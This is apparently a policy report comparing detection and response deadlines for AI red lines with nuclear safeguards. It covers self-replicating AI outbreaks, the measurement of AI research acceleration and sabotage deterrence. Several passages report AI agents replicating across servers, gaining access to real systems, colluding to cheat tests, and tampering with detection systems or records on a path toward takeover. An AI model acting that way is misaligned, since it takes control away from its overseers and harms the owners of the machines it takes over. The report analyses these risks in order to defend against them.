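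In the Hugging Face case, attribution came nine days after the break-in. That would be soon enough if the number of copies doubled every two days, but too late if it doubled daily. Most cyberattacks are publicly attributed within four months, but a four-month delay would be too long for every row of the table.

The formula leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. The last few copies are probably much harder to find than the first hundred, and missing even one restarts the process. But copies also eventually run out of suitable computers. In the standard model of growth with limited room, the population grows fastest when it fills half the available machines. If defenders can remove copies faster than that peak rate, they end the outbreak no matter when they start. With four-day doubling and 100 removals a day, this happens if there are fewer than about 2,300 vulnerable machines.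 Fixing security flaws can therefore remove the deadline, and defenders can do it without knowing who started the outbreak. Anthropic's tests on TV boxes suggest that the supply of usable machines may be much larger than the number of servers with powerful chips, which is worrying because a larger supply raises the peak growth rate.

Acting early can also reduce the number of innocent people who lose their computers. Clearing an outbreak starting on day 36 takes about 1,260 removals, mostly of machines belonging to people the system has hacked, while stopping the first copy takes only one. A cloud provider that suspended several hundred innocent customers for every real first copy it caught would still disconnect fewer machines in total. That might be acceptable if each suspension lasted an hour, but not if it happened every week, because AI companies routinely move large models between servers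 and would switch providers if this kept getting them suspended.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

Ordinary software has already spread faster than people could respond. Slammer, a 376-byte worm, began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine failures.

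Even if defenders could have removed 1,000 copies a second, they would have had less than two minutes to start. Network operators responded quickly, and within an hour many were blocking the kind of message that Slammer used to spread. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

Nobody has ever publicly identified Slammer's author, so this report treats the attribution time as infinite. The operators could block the worm without knowing who wrote it. All its messages went to one numbered port that few other programs used, so blocking that port harmed hardly anyone. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the same port as ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm did. Microsoft had also released a fix six months earlier that would have fully protected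 any machine it was installed on.

AI systems are unlikely to match Slammer's speed soon. The Qwen3.5 weights are about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the single message that carried Slammer, and setting up each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests. But an AI system can try another way in when the first one fails, so a single fix or a blocked port would not stop it.

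Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms have to be automatic. The growth model supports this conclusion, because automatic defences can remove a share of all copies instead of a fixed number. If copies double every four days, removing 16 per cent of them each day shrinks a population of any size. If they double daily, the defences must remove more than half each day. An automatic system that powerful would also repeat any mistake on every machine it covered.

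### Who answers for a copy that nobody runs?

In Palisade's chain, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba copied itself from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India. In a real outbreak, the owners of the last three servers would be victims. Alibaba would have published a model that anyone could download, and the person who gave the first instruction might have meant to start a small experiment. Air and colleagues describe the likely result of uncontrolled spread as a population of agents "that no one owns". The Decoder reports that Palisade expects shutting down such a population across borders to be a jurisdictional nightmare.

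The weights identify the model. If only the developer holds them, the search narrows to that company and anyone who has stolen from it. If the weights are public, investigators learn very little from them and have to trace the copies back from machine to machine. The Toronto worm reached five generations on average. If investigators can trace a copy to its parent 80 per cent of the time, they will get from the fifth generation back to the start in only 33 per cent of cases. Tracing other copies gives them more chances, but every copy descends from the same first machine, and its logs may be gone.

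Finding where the copying began may not settle who is responsible. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for private people's actions if it instructed, directed or controlled them. This is already hard to prove for human hackers. If an agent began copying itself on its own initiative, investigators could spend months looking for an instruction that may not exist. Attribution might then fall short of what sanctions require, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

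In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Applying this principle to replication would be faster than establishing who launched the system, because it depends on where the system is running now, which can often be determined from network records within hours. The host state would have to know about the infected machines, but a formal notice listing them would establish that knowledge, and a request for clarification could serve as the notice. A treaty could then require the state to disconnect those machines within a fixed time, without accusing it of anything.

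However, governments disagree about how far this principle binds them in cyberspace, and a state with weak institutions might fail to act in time even without ill will. A government could also abuse the notices by listing a rival's healthy servers as infected, so they would need to include evidence that the host can check, as OpenAI's list of credentials did in July.

Making developers pay for damage by escaped copies would give them a reason to prevent escapes, including unintended ones. This works best for closed models. A developer of an open-weight model would be liable for anything that millions of strangers did with the weights, and few companies would publish weights on those terms.

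### Would anyone notice?

Many security experts think defenders would easily catch a self-copying AI system. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be easy to notice. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of Anthropic's tests in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis.

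O'Reilly's argument is strong for a well-monitored office network, but weaker for a data centre where customers move models around all day, or for home televisions, which few people monitor. According to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder, which is longer than the deadline if copies double daily.

Developers can miss what their own models do for even longer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. None of the incidents involved replication, but a system that copied itself in January and was discovered in August would have had seven months to spread.

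Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents, ended the investigation far more worried than O'Reilly or Martin. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months. She found agents that gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the group, where she had expected a few separate escapes. The agents put little effort into hiding from people, and she thinks they could have hidden much better.

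In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents stay inside the company, so no model has to move 100 gigabytes out undetected. The agents interfere with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models, while the company hands more of its work to AI. Cotra considers it plausible that this could end in a takeover, though her six-month forecast covers only the first step.

Both views could be right, because one concerns the open internet and the other concerns the inside of an AI company. For now, a system spreading across the internet would probably be slow, and its data transfers would reveal it on any monitored network. Cotra's forecast relies on very rapid progress, and agents that cooperated to cheat on a test may not cooperate for months to deceive a company. But in July, agents worked together inside a leading developer for days while its staff misread the warnings, so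 her concern is harder to dismiss than the one about hijacked televisions.

When the copies are inside a company, it is clear who is responsible, and the owner can turn everything off. The deadline for doing so depends less on the number of copies than on how long the monitoring remains trustworthy. Once agents can alter the records staff rely on, the company may not know it has anything to shut down. It could guard against this by regularly comparing the work its chips are doing with the jobs people have approved, using measurements the agents cannot access. A false alarm would waste some hours of computing.

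## Sudden gains in capability

Some proposed red lines would limit how capable AI systems may become, or how much of the work of improving themselves they may do. A company could cross such a line even if no AI agent disobeyed instructions and no copy of a model left its data centres. The breach might be a single training run, or a gradual speed-up in research that looks unremarkable from week to week.

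A sudden gain in capability has no victim to raise an alarm. Hugging Face had its own logs, but a government worried about a rival's training run has only satellite pictures of a data centre, whatever its spies can get, and whatever the company publishes. The government will usually know who is responsible, because few companies own enough chips, but it will find it harder to establish that a breach has occurred. The irreversibility time is also harder to estimate. It ends when a company, a state or the AI system itself is so far ahead that nobody else can stop it. Inspectors can estimate a country's nuclear breakout time by measuring its stock of uranium, but there is no equivalent stock to measure here.

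### Two months to check a leap

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Outsiders had some reason to be sceptical, since a company benefits commercially from seeming to own a dangerously powerful model. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

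On the old trend, models would have reached that level in about November. If other developers were keeping to the trend, defenders had seven months before the ability became common, and the outside check took two of those months. That meets the timing condition comfortably, but only because Anthropic had restricted the model before anyone else had evidence. A government without access to the model would have had no evidence to act on in April. A false alarm would have done fairly little harm, because most customers waited about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class, with extra safeguards, in June.

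A single jump in capability does not prove that progress has sped up. Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. By the company's calculation, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend, and Mythos Preview may have scored higher simply because it was a bigger model.

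The same figures show that a real change of pace becomes visible slowly. If progress doubled in speed, the scores would rise above the old trend line by 13.6 points a year and take about five months to get as far above it as Mythos did in one jump.

Tests can also become too easy to measure how much a model has improved. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in a test suite run by METR, an independent evaluator. METR could tell that the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much, so it was unclear whether the apparent acceleration in capabilities at the time was real or a statistical artefact.

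### A doubling that took a year to measure

Later in the year, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its assessment on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index alone gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

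METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. The overall estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these informal polls little weight, but even accurate answers would be compatible with a doubling of overall speed. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole process runs only about 1.85 times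 as fast.

Outsiders could not have found this by testing Anthropic's products, because three of the models behind the finding finished training between July and October and Anthropic had released none of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in capability at Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) A foreign government relying on public releases could have concluded in good faith that there had been no sustained acceleration.

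Even people with access kept changing their estimates.

| Date in 2026 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic finds it increasingly hard to rule out that its models have crossed an earlier threshold for automated research |
| 8 May | METR finds that Anthropic's February risk report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| August | Anthropic's next risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
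| September | Anthropic estimates a factor of at least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR estimates a factor of about two |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares that it has met its threshold for a doubling |

In its May review, METR (2026) thought that a staff survey in the February report provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI could do all of the research. The August report addressed acceleration, but METR said that it "overall understates" what was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

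Attribution took 13 months, counting from October 2025, and even then the plausible range ran from a modest speed-up to a tripling. That count somewhat overstates the delay for a red line against AI-driven research, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. But the conditions for attribution were also unusually good, because the company gave METR about 15 interviews with key staff and made two of its own experts on the subject available to help.

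### Whose confidence counts?

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and which findings depended on it, but not what it was.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The concern is legitimate. A public accusation can include an intruder's network address without teaching anyone to break in, but a full explanation of why research has sped up may teach other developers how to speed up theirs. Publishing it could shorten the irreversibility time for all of them.

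On a confidence ladder, the people who hold the evidence may therefore reach a given level of confidence months before the people who must act on it. In October, METR's researchers could be fairly sure of a speed-up, though not of its size, while a government that had to rely on their word was not. A treaty would have to specify whose confidence counts at each rung, and probably give a small group of officials the unredacted evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena it. That might work for Congress, but Chinese officials would still have to trust an American evaluator's account of an American company.

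### The same investigation covers more progress

Faster progress shortens the irreversibility time even if investigators work at the same speed as before. Suppose a company becomes impossible to stop once it has made another year's worth of progress at the old pace. The table compares that deadline with an 11-week investigation, the length of METR's.

| Pace compared with before | Old-pace progress during the investigation | Time until the deadline |
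|---|---|---|
| Same | 11 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 1.3 times | 14 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 2 times | 22 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 3 times | 33 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 5 times | 55 weeks | 10 weeks |

If governments then need 13 weeks to agree on and carry out a response, the investigation and response together take 24 weeks. That meets the deadline with two weeks to spare if the pace has doubled, but misses it by about seven weeks if the pace has tripled. METR's range includes both possibilities, so a coalition could not have learned from METR's investigation whether it still had time. The investigation alone would miss the deadline if the pace were more than about 4.7 times the old one.

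Routine reviews have the same difficulty. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports about three months after each report came out. If progress were twice as fast, those three months would bring as much change as six months did at the old pace. In the Mythos case, if every developer had been moving twice as fast, the seven-month lead would have lasted three and a half months, and the two-month outside check would have taken more than half of it.

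The table assumes that the pace stays constant after its initial rise. AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising it. If the pace starts at s times the old one and doubles every d months, the time needed to make P months of old-pace progress is

d × log₂(1 + P × ln 2 / (s × d))

If the pace of progress starts at twice the old pace (s = 2) and doubles every six months (d = 6), a year of progress at the old pace takes 4.6 months, compared with six at a steady doubled pace. Five years of progress takes 13 months instead of 30. A rising pace cuts the remaining time by a larger share when the danger is further away, so a coalition that believes it has years left could have much less time.

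METR saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in its final view. A six-month doubling of the pace is an assumption made for the arithmetic, not a forecast.

### Acting on what has not happened yet

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to meet it is a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI plausibly contributed a substantial part of it and it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the doubling refers to progress in what its models can do overall, not to its researchers' productivity.

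The policy applies if the company does "observe or expect" such a doubling. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to announce that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two earlier revisions to the same passage. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

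A company that expects progress to speed up can respond sooner, because test scores measure research that is already finished. On Anthropic's index, a doubling in the rate of progress would take about five months to lift scores as far above the old trend as Mythos was. A company that correctly foresaw the doubling on its first day could start responding about five months earlier than one that waited for scores to rise that far.

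It also avoids a question that more data may not settle. After a year of data, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 still contained two, so nobody could say with 95 per cent confidence whether the pace had doubled. If the true factor is very close to two, further data will only narrow the interval around two. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97. At that speed, two years of progress take a year and about six days. The six days have no practical importance, but under a strict rule they would decide whether a breach had occurred. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July, though most of the researchers who worked on the question at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

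The trigger lacks proof. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Its forecasts were among the material it removed from METR's report, so readers cannot judge whether the declaration was early, late or about right. An outside body could score a company's forecasts against later results, but a company that filed one each quarter would need two and a half years to build a record of ten. Successful warnings would also distort the score, because a forecast of dangerous acceleration would look wrong if it led to a slowdown that prevented the acceleration.

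Forecasts can also underestimate acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated OpenAI's agents, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and a trigger based on those expectations would not have gone off.

How much the missing proof matters depends on the response. Anthropic's declaration triggers plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and test its models for hidden goals. These steps cost money but do little damage if the acceleration never comes. If an unnecessary round of monitoring is a loss of 2 and missing a real acceleration is a loss of 100, the formula in the worked example justifies monitoring at any probability above 2 per cent. A forecast is therefore enough to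 justify monitoring, but it is a poor basis for sanctions, since three in ten companies penalised on an accurate 70 per cent forecast would never have crossed the line.

A rule triggered by an expected doubling also works better when a company applies it to itself. Anthropic held the relevant data and chose to declare. If a treaty required a halt under the same wording, every company would have a reason to forecast slightly less than a doubling, and outsiders would struggle to prove the forecast wrong. The forecast should therefore come from people who would not lose from a halt. McCandlish mentions a separate commitment by Anthropic to embed outside evaluators in the company. If those evaluators already knew the data and could report within two weeks instead of 11, the nine weeks saved would, at a doubled pace, equal 18 weeks of progress at the old pace.

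### Deterring a dash for superintelligence

States may act before evaluators reach a conclusion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. It would therefore sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks on data centres and if necessary with physical strikes. Each side knows this, so neither should try to race ahead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that has helped to deter nuclear war.

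*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the target can see the missiles in time to retaliate and knows who launched them. AI development has no equivalent moment, because a company can add a few more chips and run slightly larger training runs each month without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. It might use hidden or scattered data centres, and even if it works in the open, foreigners may misjudge how dangerous the result is.

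Their best objection is that there is no clear line, and the events of 2026 support it. METR's researchers had extraordinary access and still could not tell a factor of 1.3 from a factor of 3. In a reply posted under the article, a defender of the paper proposes a more visible line, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. The defender argues that such an effort would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

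A line drawn at full automation would be easier to recognise, but it may come late. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting people, not by doing research alone, so the pace roughly doubled before anyone reached that line. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the work could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. A rival that waited for full automation would start counting the remaining time when it might already be short.

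The dash itself is easier to attribute than a response to it, such as sabotage, because the owner of a giant data centre is usually known. If a training run fails, its owner may not know whether a foreign government or a criminal sabotaged it, or whether an engineer made a mistake. Wildeford and Delaney also warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. A state that retaliated quickly could hit the wrong country, but investigating first would mean the delays of four months or more that are common after cyberattacks.

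### Would a rival have time to notice?

Delaney's solo paper, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is more sympathetic to the theory. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China sabotages, and he divides the argument into three claims.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
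| If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that the mechanism slows AI development by at least six months.

The first claim depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. China may notice too late if takeoff lasts a few weeks, but if it lasts many years, China can probably keep up by copying or stealing American models, so it has no reason to attack. Delaney thinks that a takeoff over months to years would probably leave time to notice, and that a sudden jump would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady. METR's finding makes that steadiness less reassuring, because outsiders needed a year to measure a change of pace, and a similar delay could take up much of an 18-month takeoff. The finding does not show that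 takeoff will be over in weeks.

Unlike a treaty's ladder of responses, sabotage doesn't require a government to persuade other countries that its evidence is sound. A single government can prepare it secretly and carry it out alone, so the response lag may be days. Sabotage can also lengthen the irreversibility time. If a project is moving at twice its old pace, a six-month delay prevents as much progress as the project would previously have made in a year.

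Yet gradual escalation can use up the time gained. Delaney suggests that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would signal its limits to the United States and leave room for negotiation. If China waited a month for an answer after each of four steps, the escalation would take four months. In the example with a one-year deadline, China would have six months at twice the old pace, which is enough, but only four months at three times the old pace, and the escalation would use all of them.

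The greater danger is that fear of being late makes attacks on weak evidence look reasonable. Suppose a cyberattack does 20 units of damage and has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that does 1,000, so its expected damage is 120. Losing the race would also do 1,000 units of damage, and the attack has an even chance of preventing that. If the rival is making a dash, attacking reduces expected damage from 1,000 to 620, a saving of 380. If it isn't, attacking adds 120. Attacking therefore reduces expected damage at any confidence above 120/(120 + 380), or 24 per cent. At exactly that level of confidence, about three in four attacks would hit a rival that was not making a dash.

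If the chance of war is 30 per cent instead of 10, the threshold rises to 64 per cent, and the attacker has to wait for evidence that may arrive too late. With evidence as poor as outsiders have now, a state following MAIM can hardly act both quickly and carefully. MAIM's defenders can fairly answer that deterrence succeeds when nobody has to attack. Delaney notes that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and that this uncertainty still restrains it. Uncertainty works better as a deterrent when the side being deterred knows it is approaching a limit. Anthropic itself noticed one acceleration only after it had happened, so a government might not know that a company on its territory was alarming a rival.

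Making AI projects easier to watch would help both sides avoid mistakes, but it conflicts with protecting the model weights. One option Delaney lists for people who favour MAIM is to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and could stop them with a cyberattack instead of a missile. Weaker security would also let an intelligence service steal the weights. Inspectors or embedded evaluators could give rivals some of that visibility without weakening security, if the rivals trusted them.

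A slowdown would lengthen everyone's deadline without anyone having to prove a breach. On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang opposed it. In the example, halving the pace to its old rate would restore the deadline from 26 weeks to 52. If the danger was never real, the slowdown would needlessly delay progress on everything else AI is useful for. Each company would also want evidence that the others had slowed down, which continuous checks on their chips might provide. Without it, the companies that kept the agreement could fall behind one that broke it, and take a year to find out.

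## Nuclear safeguards and breakout time

Since the 1970s, nuclear inspectors have compared the time needed to detect a breach with the time needed to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which are checks that a country is not moving uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to them by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cochran (2005) explains in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that their purpose is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the risk of early detection is supposed to deter anyone from trying.

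That wording did not specify how much material was significant or how soon was timely. In 1977 a group of technical advisers proposed numbers, which the Agency accepted as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The timeliness goal is the longest the Agency wants to take to detect a diversion.

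| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in chemical compounds or unused fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001. The 2022 edition has the same quantities and conversion times but no longer lists the goals, because the IAEA now tailors its inspections to each country.

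### Days to convert, a month to detect

According to the 2001 Glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but for metal it is longer. If inspectors come once a month, a state that takes metal the day after they leave could finish making bomb parts about three weeks before they return. Even if the state took the metal on a random day and the next inspection was certain to reveal the theft, inspectors would discover it within ten days in only a third of cases.

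Each detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time for its material, so a detection that just meets the goal leaves no time to respond.

Cochran compares the estimate for metal with the Hiroshima bomb. He calculates that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less, so he thinks seven to ten days is realistic and calls a one-month goal "puzzling". But he thinks both periods are far too short for diplomacy. The parts would be ready before the Agency's staff could finish a report to their board, let alone before the board could pass it to the UN Security Council. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) conclude that for metal, timely detection "is not possible".

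In the Agency's defence, conversion time is a worst-case estimate. It assumes the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with dummy parts and made the rest of the bomb. Few states would be that well prepared, and the preparations might expose them. The Agency also uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits.

The IAEA has not always met its own timeliness goals. In 2000 it fully met them at 85 per cent of the facilities with material that could go directly into a bomb, according to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute. Patrick Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that the Agency lacks the resources to meet the goals everywhere, and that there is little evidence that it has prevented a diversion in time.

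### From missing material to an accusation

A discrepancy in the accounts is rarely enough to accuse anyone. The 2001 Glossary puts the usual false alarm rate for statistical tests at 5 per cent or less, and the chance of detecting a real diversion at 90 per cent for stricter checks and 20 per cent for looser ones. Suppose inspectors run 1,000 of the stricter tests with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and two of the tests cover real diversions. They can expect about 50 false alarms and about two real ones, so fewer than 4 per cent of the alarms would be real.

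The Agency has something like a scale of confidence, although it does not assign probabilities to the levels. Inspectors first ask the operator to explain a discrepancy. If it involves a significant quantity, they treat it as a possible anomaly and investigate further. The board can eventually find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

At plants that handle plutonium in bulk, measurement error can keep confidence in attribution low indefinitely. Cochran considers a small plant that each year extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel containing about 800 kg of it. The accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent, or 4 to 8 kg. A plant ten times larger could lose a bomb's worth in about a month, and no one could tell whether the cause was theft or error. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports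 that anomalies at plants in Japan and Europe went unresolved for years or decades, partly because the Agency was reluctant to call them violations.

Safeguards rules make attribution much easier by covering diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". According to an IAEA article, this means inspectors do not have to establish what the missing material was for, so a state that cannot account for 8 kg of plutonium has a problem regardless of its intent.

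### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, questioned the emphasis on detection 16 years before the experts proposed their numbers. His *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argues that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961) considers why those consequences might never come.

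Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises Iklé's reasons for doubting that detection alone deters violations. World opinion against a violator fades quickly, and the injured country may not want to jeopardise its other policies by responding. Economic sanctions are more likely to stop cautious violators than adventurous ones. A military build-up that only restores the balance is a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than without the treaty. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the other side must be ready to go further, spending more on defence and risking an arms race.

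Suppose successful cheating is worth 100 to a state, which keeps the gain only if nobody responds. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats and other countries always respond, any penalty above about 11 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If they respond to only one detected violation in four, the penalty must exceed about 344. That is almost as bad as catching only 20 per cent of cheats and always responding, which requires a penalty above 400.

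North Korea is the clearest example. In 1992 the Agency's samples showed that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared, and the board found it in non-compliance in April 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other countries had more than 13 years to respond, and a 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight of them, but no response stopped the programme permanently. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that people who cite North Korea as proof of the treaty's failure overlook how well the treaty detects violations. That is a reasonable defence of the inspectors, but it does not answer Iklé's objection.

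The usual reply is that the risk of discovery deters states anyway. An IAEA publication describes safeguards as a warning system and a deterrent. Strait's *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) distinguishes the chance of getting caught from a second effect of inspections, which is that they can make cheating less rewarding. For example, a state that fears inspectors may have to use a small hidden plant and wait years for a bomb it could otherwise have had in months.

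History gives this some support. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all made their weapons material at plants outside safeguards. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq took the risk and began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the Agency checked only twice a year. The Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991.

Deterrence also depends on the expected response. The Belfer Center attributes deterrence to the likelihood of discovery "and subsequent enforcement action", which is close to Iklé's argument. Slow detection is easier to defend if safeguards exist mainly to reassure a country's neighbours, because a month's delay matters much less to a neighbour who only wants to know that nothing is missing. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reports that many member states were already putting more emphasis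 on reassurance.

### Iran's breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed the response lag by seeking to lengthen breakout time, which in Iran's case usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the US government estimated this at two to three months, and the negotiators wanted to extend it to about a year. Iran agreed to run fewer centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, and to keep only a small stock of enriched uranium.

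A one-year breakout time left room for slow procedures. Iran could delay inspectors at a suspicious site for up to 24 days, and restoring UN sanctions took 30 days after a formal complaint. If inspectors first needed 30 days to notice something, the whole process could take 84 days, less than a quarter of the year.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes more than 95 per cent of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. A senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days in February 2023. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than a week.

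Better inspections could not make up for such short breakout times. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). If they had noticed a breakout within a day, governments would have had about 11 days to respond in 2023 and fewer than six in 2025. The 24-day access procedure would have taken longer than either.

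### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but did not find that it was building a bomb. According to a later report by the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Most of that activity dated from the early 2000s or before, so attribution had taken about two decades.

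Israeli strikes began the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the board's vote did not cause it.

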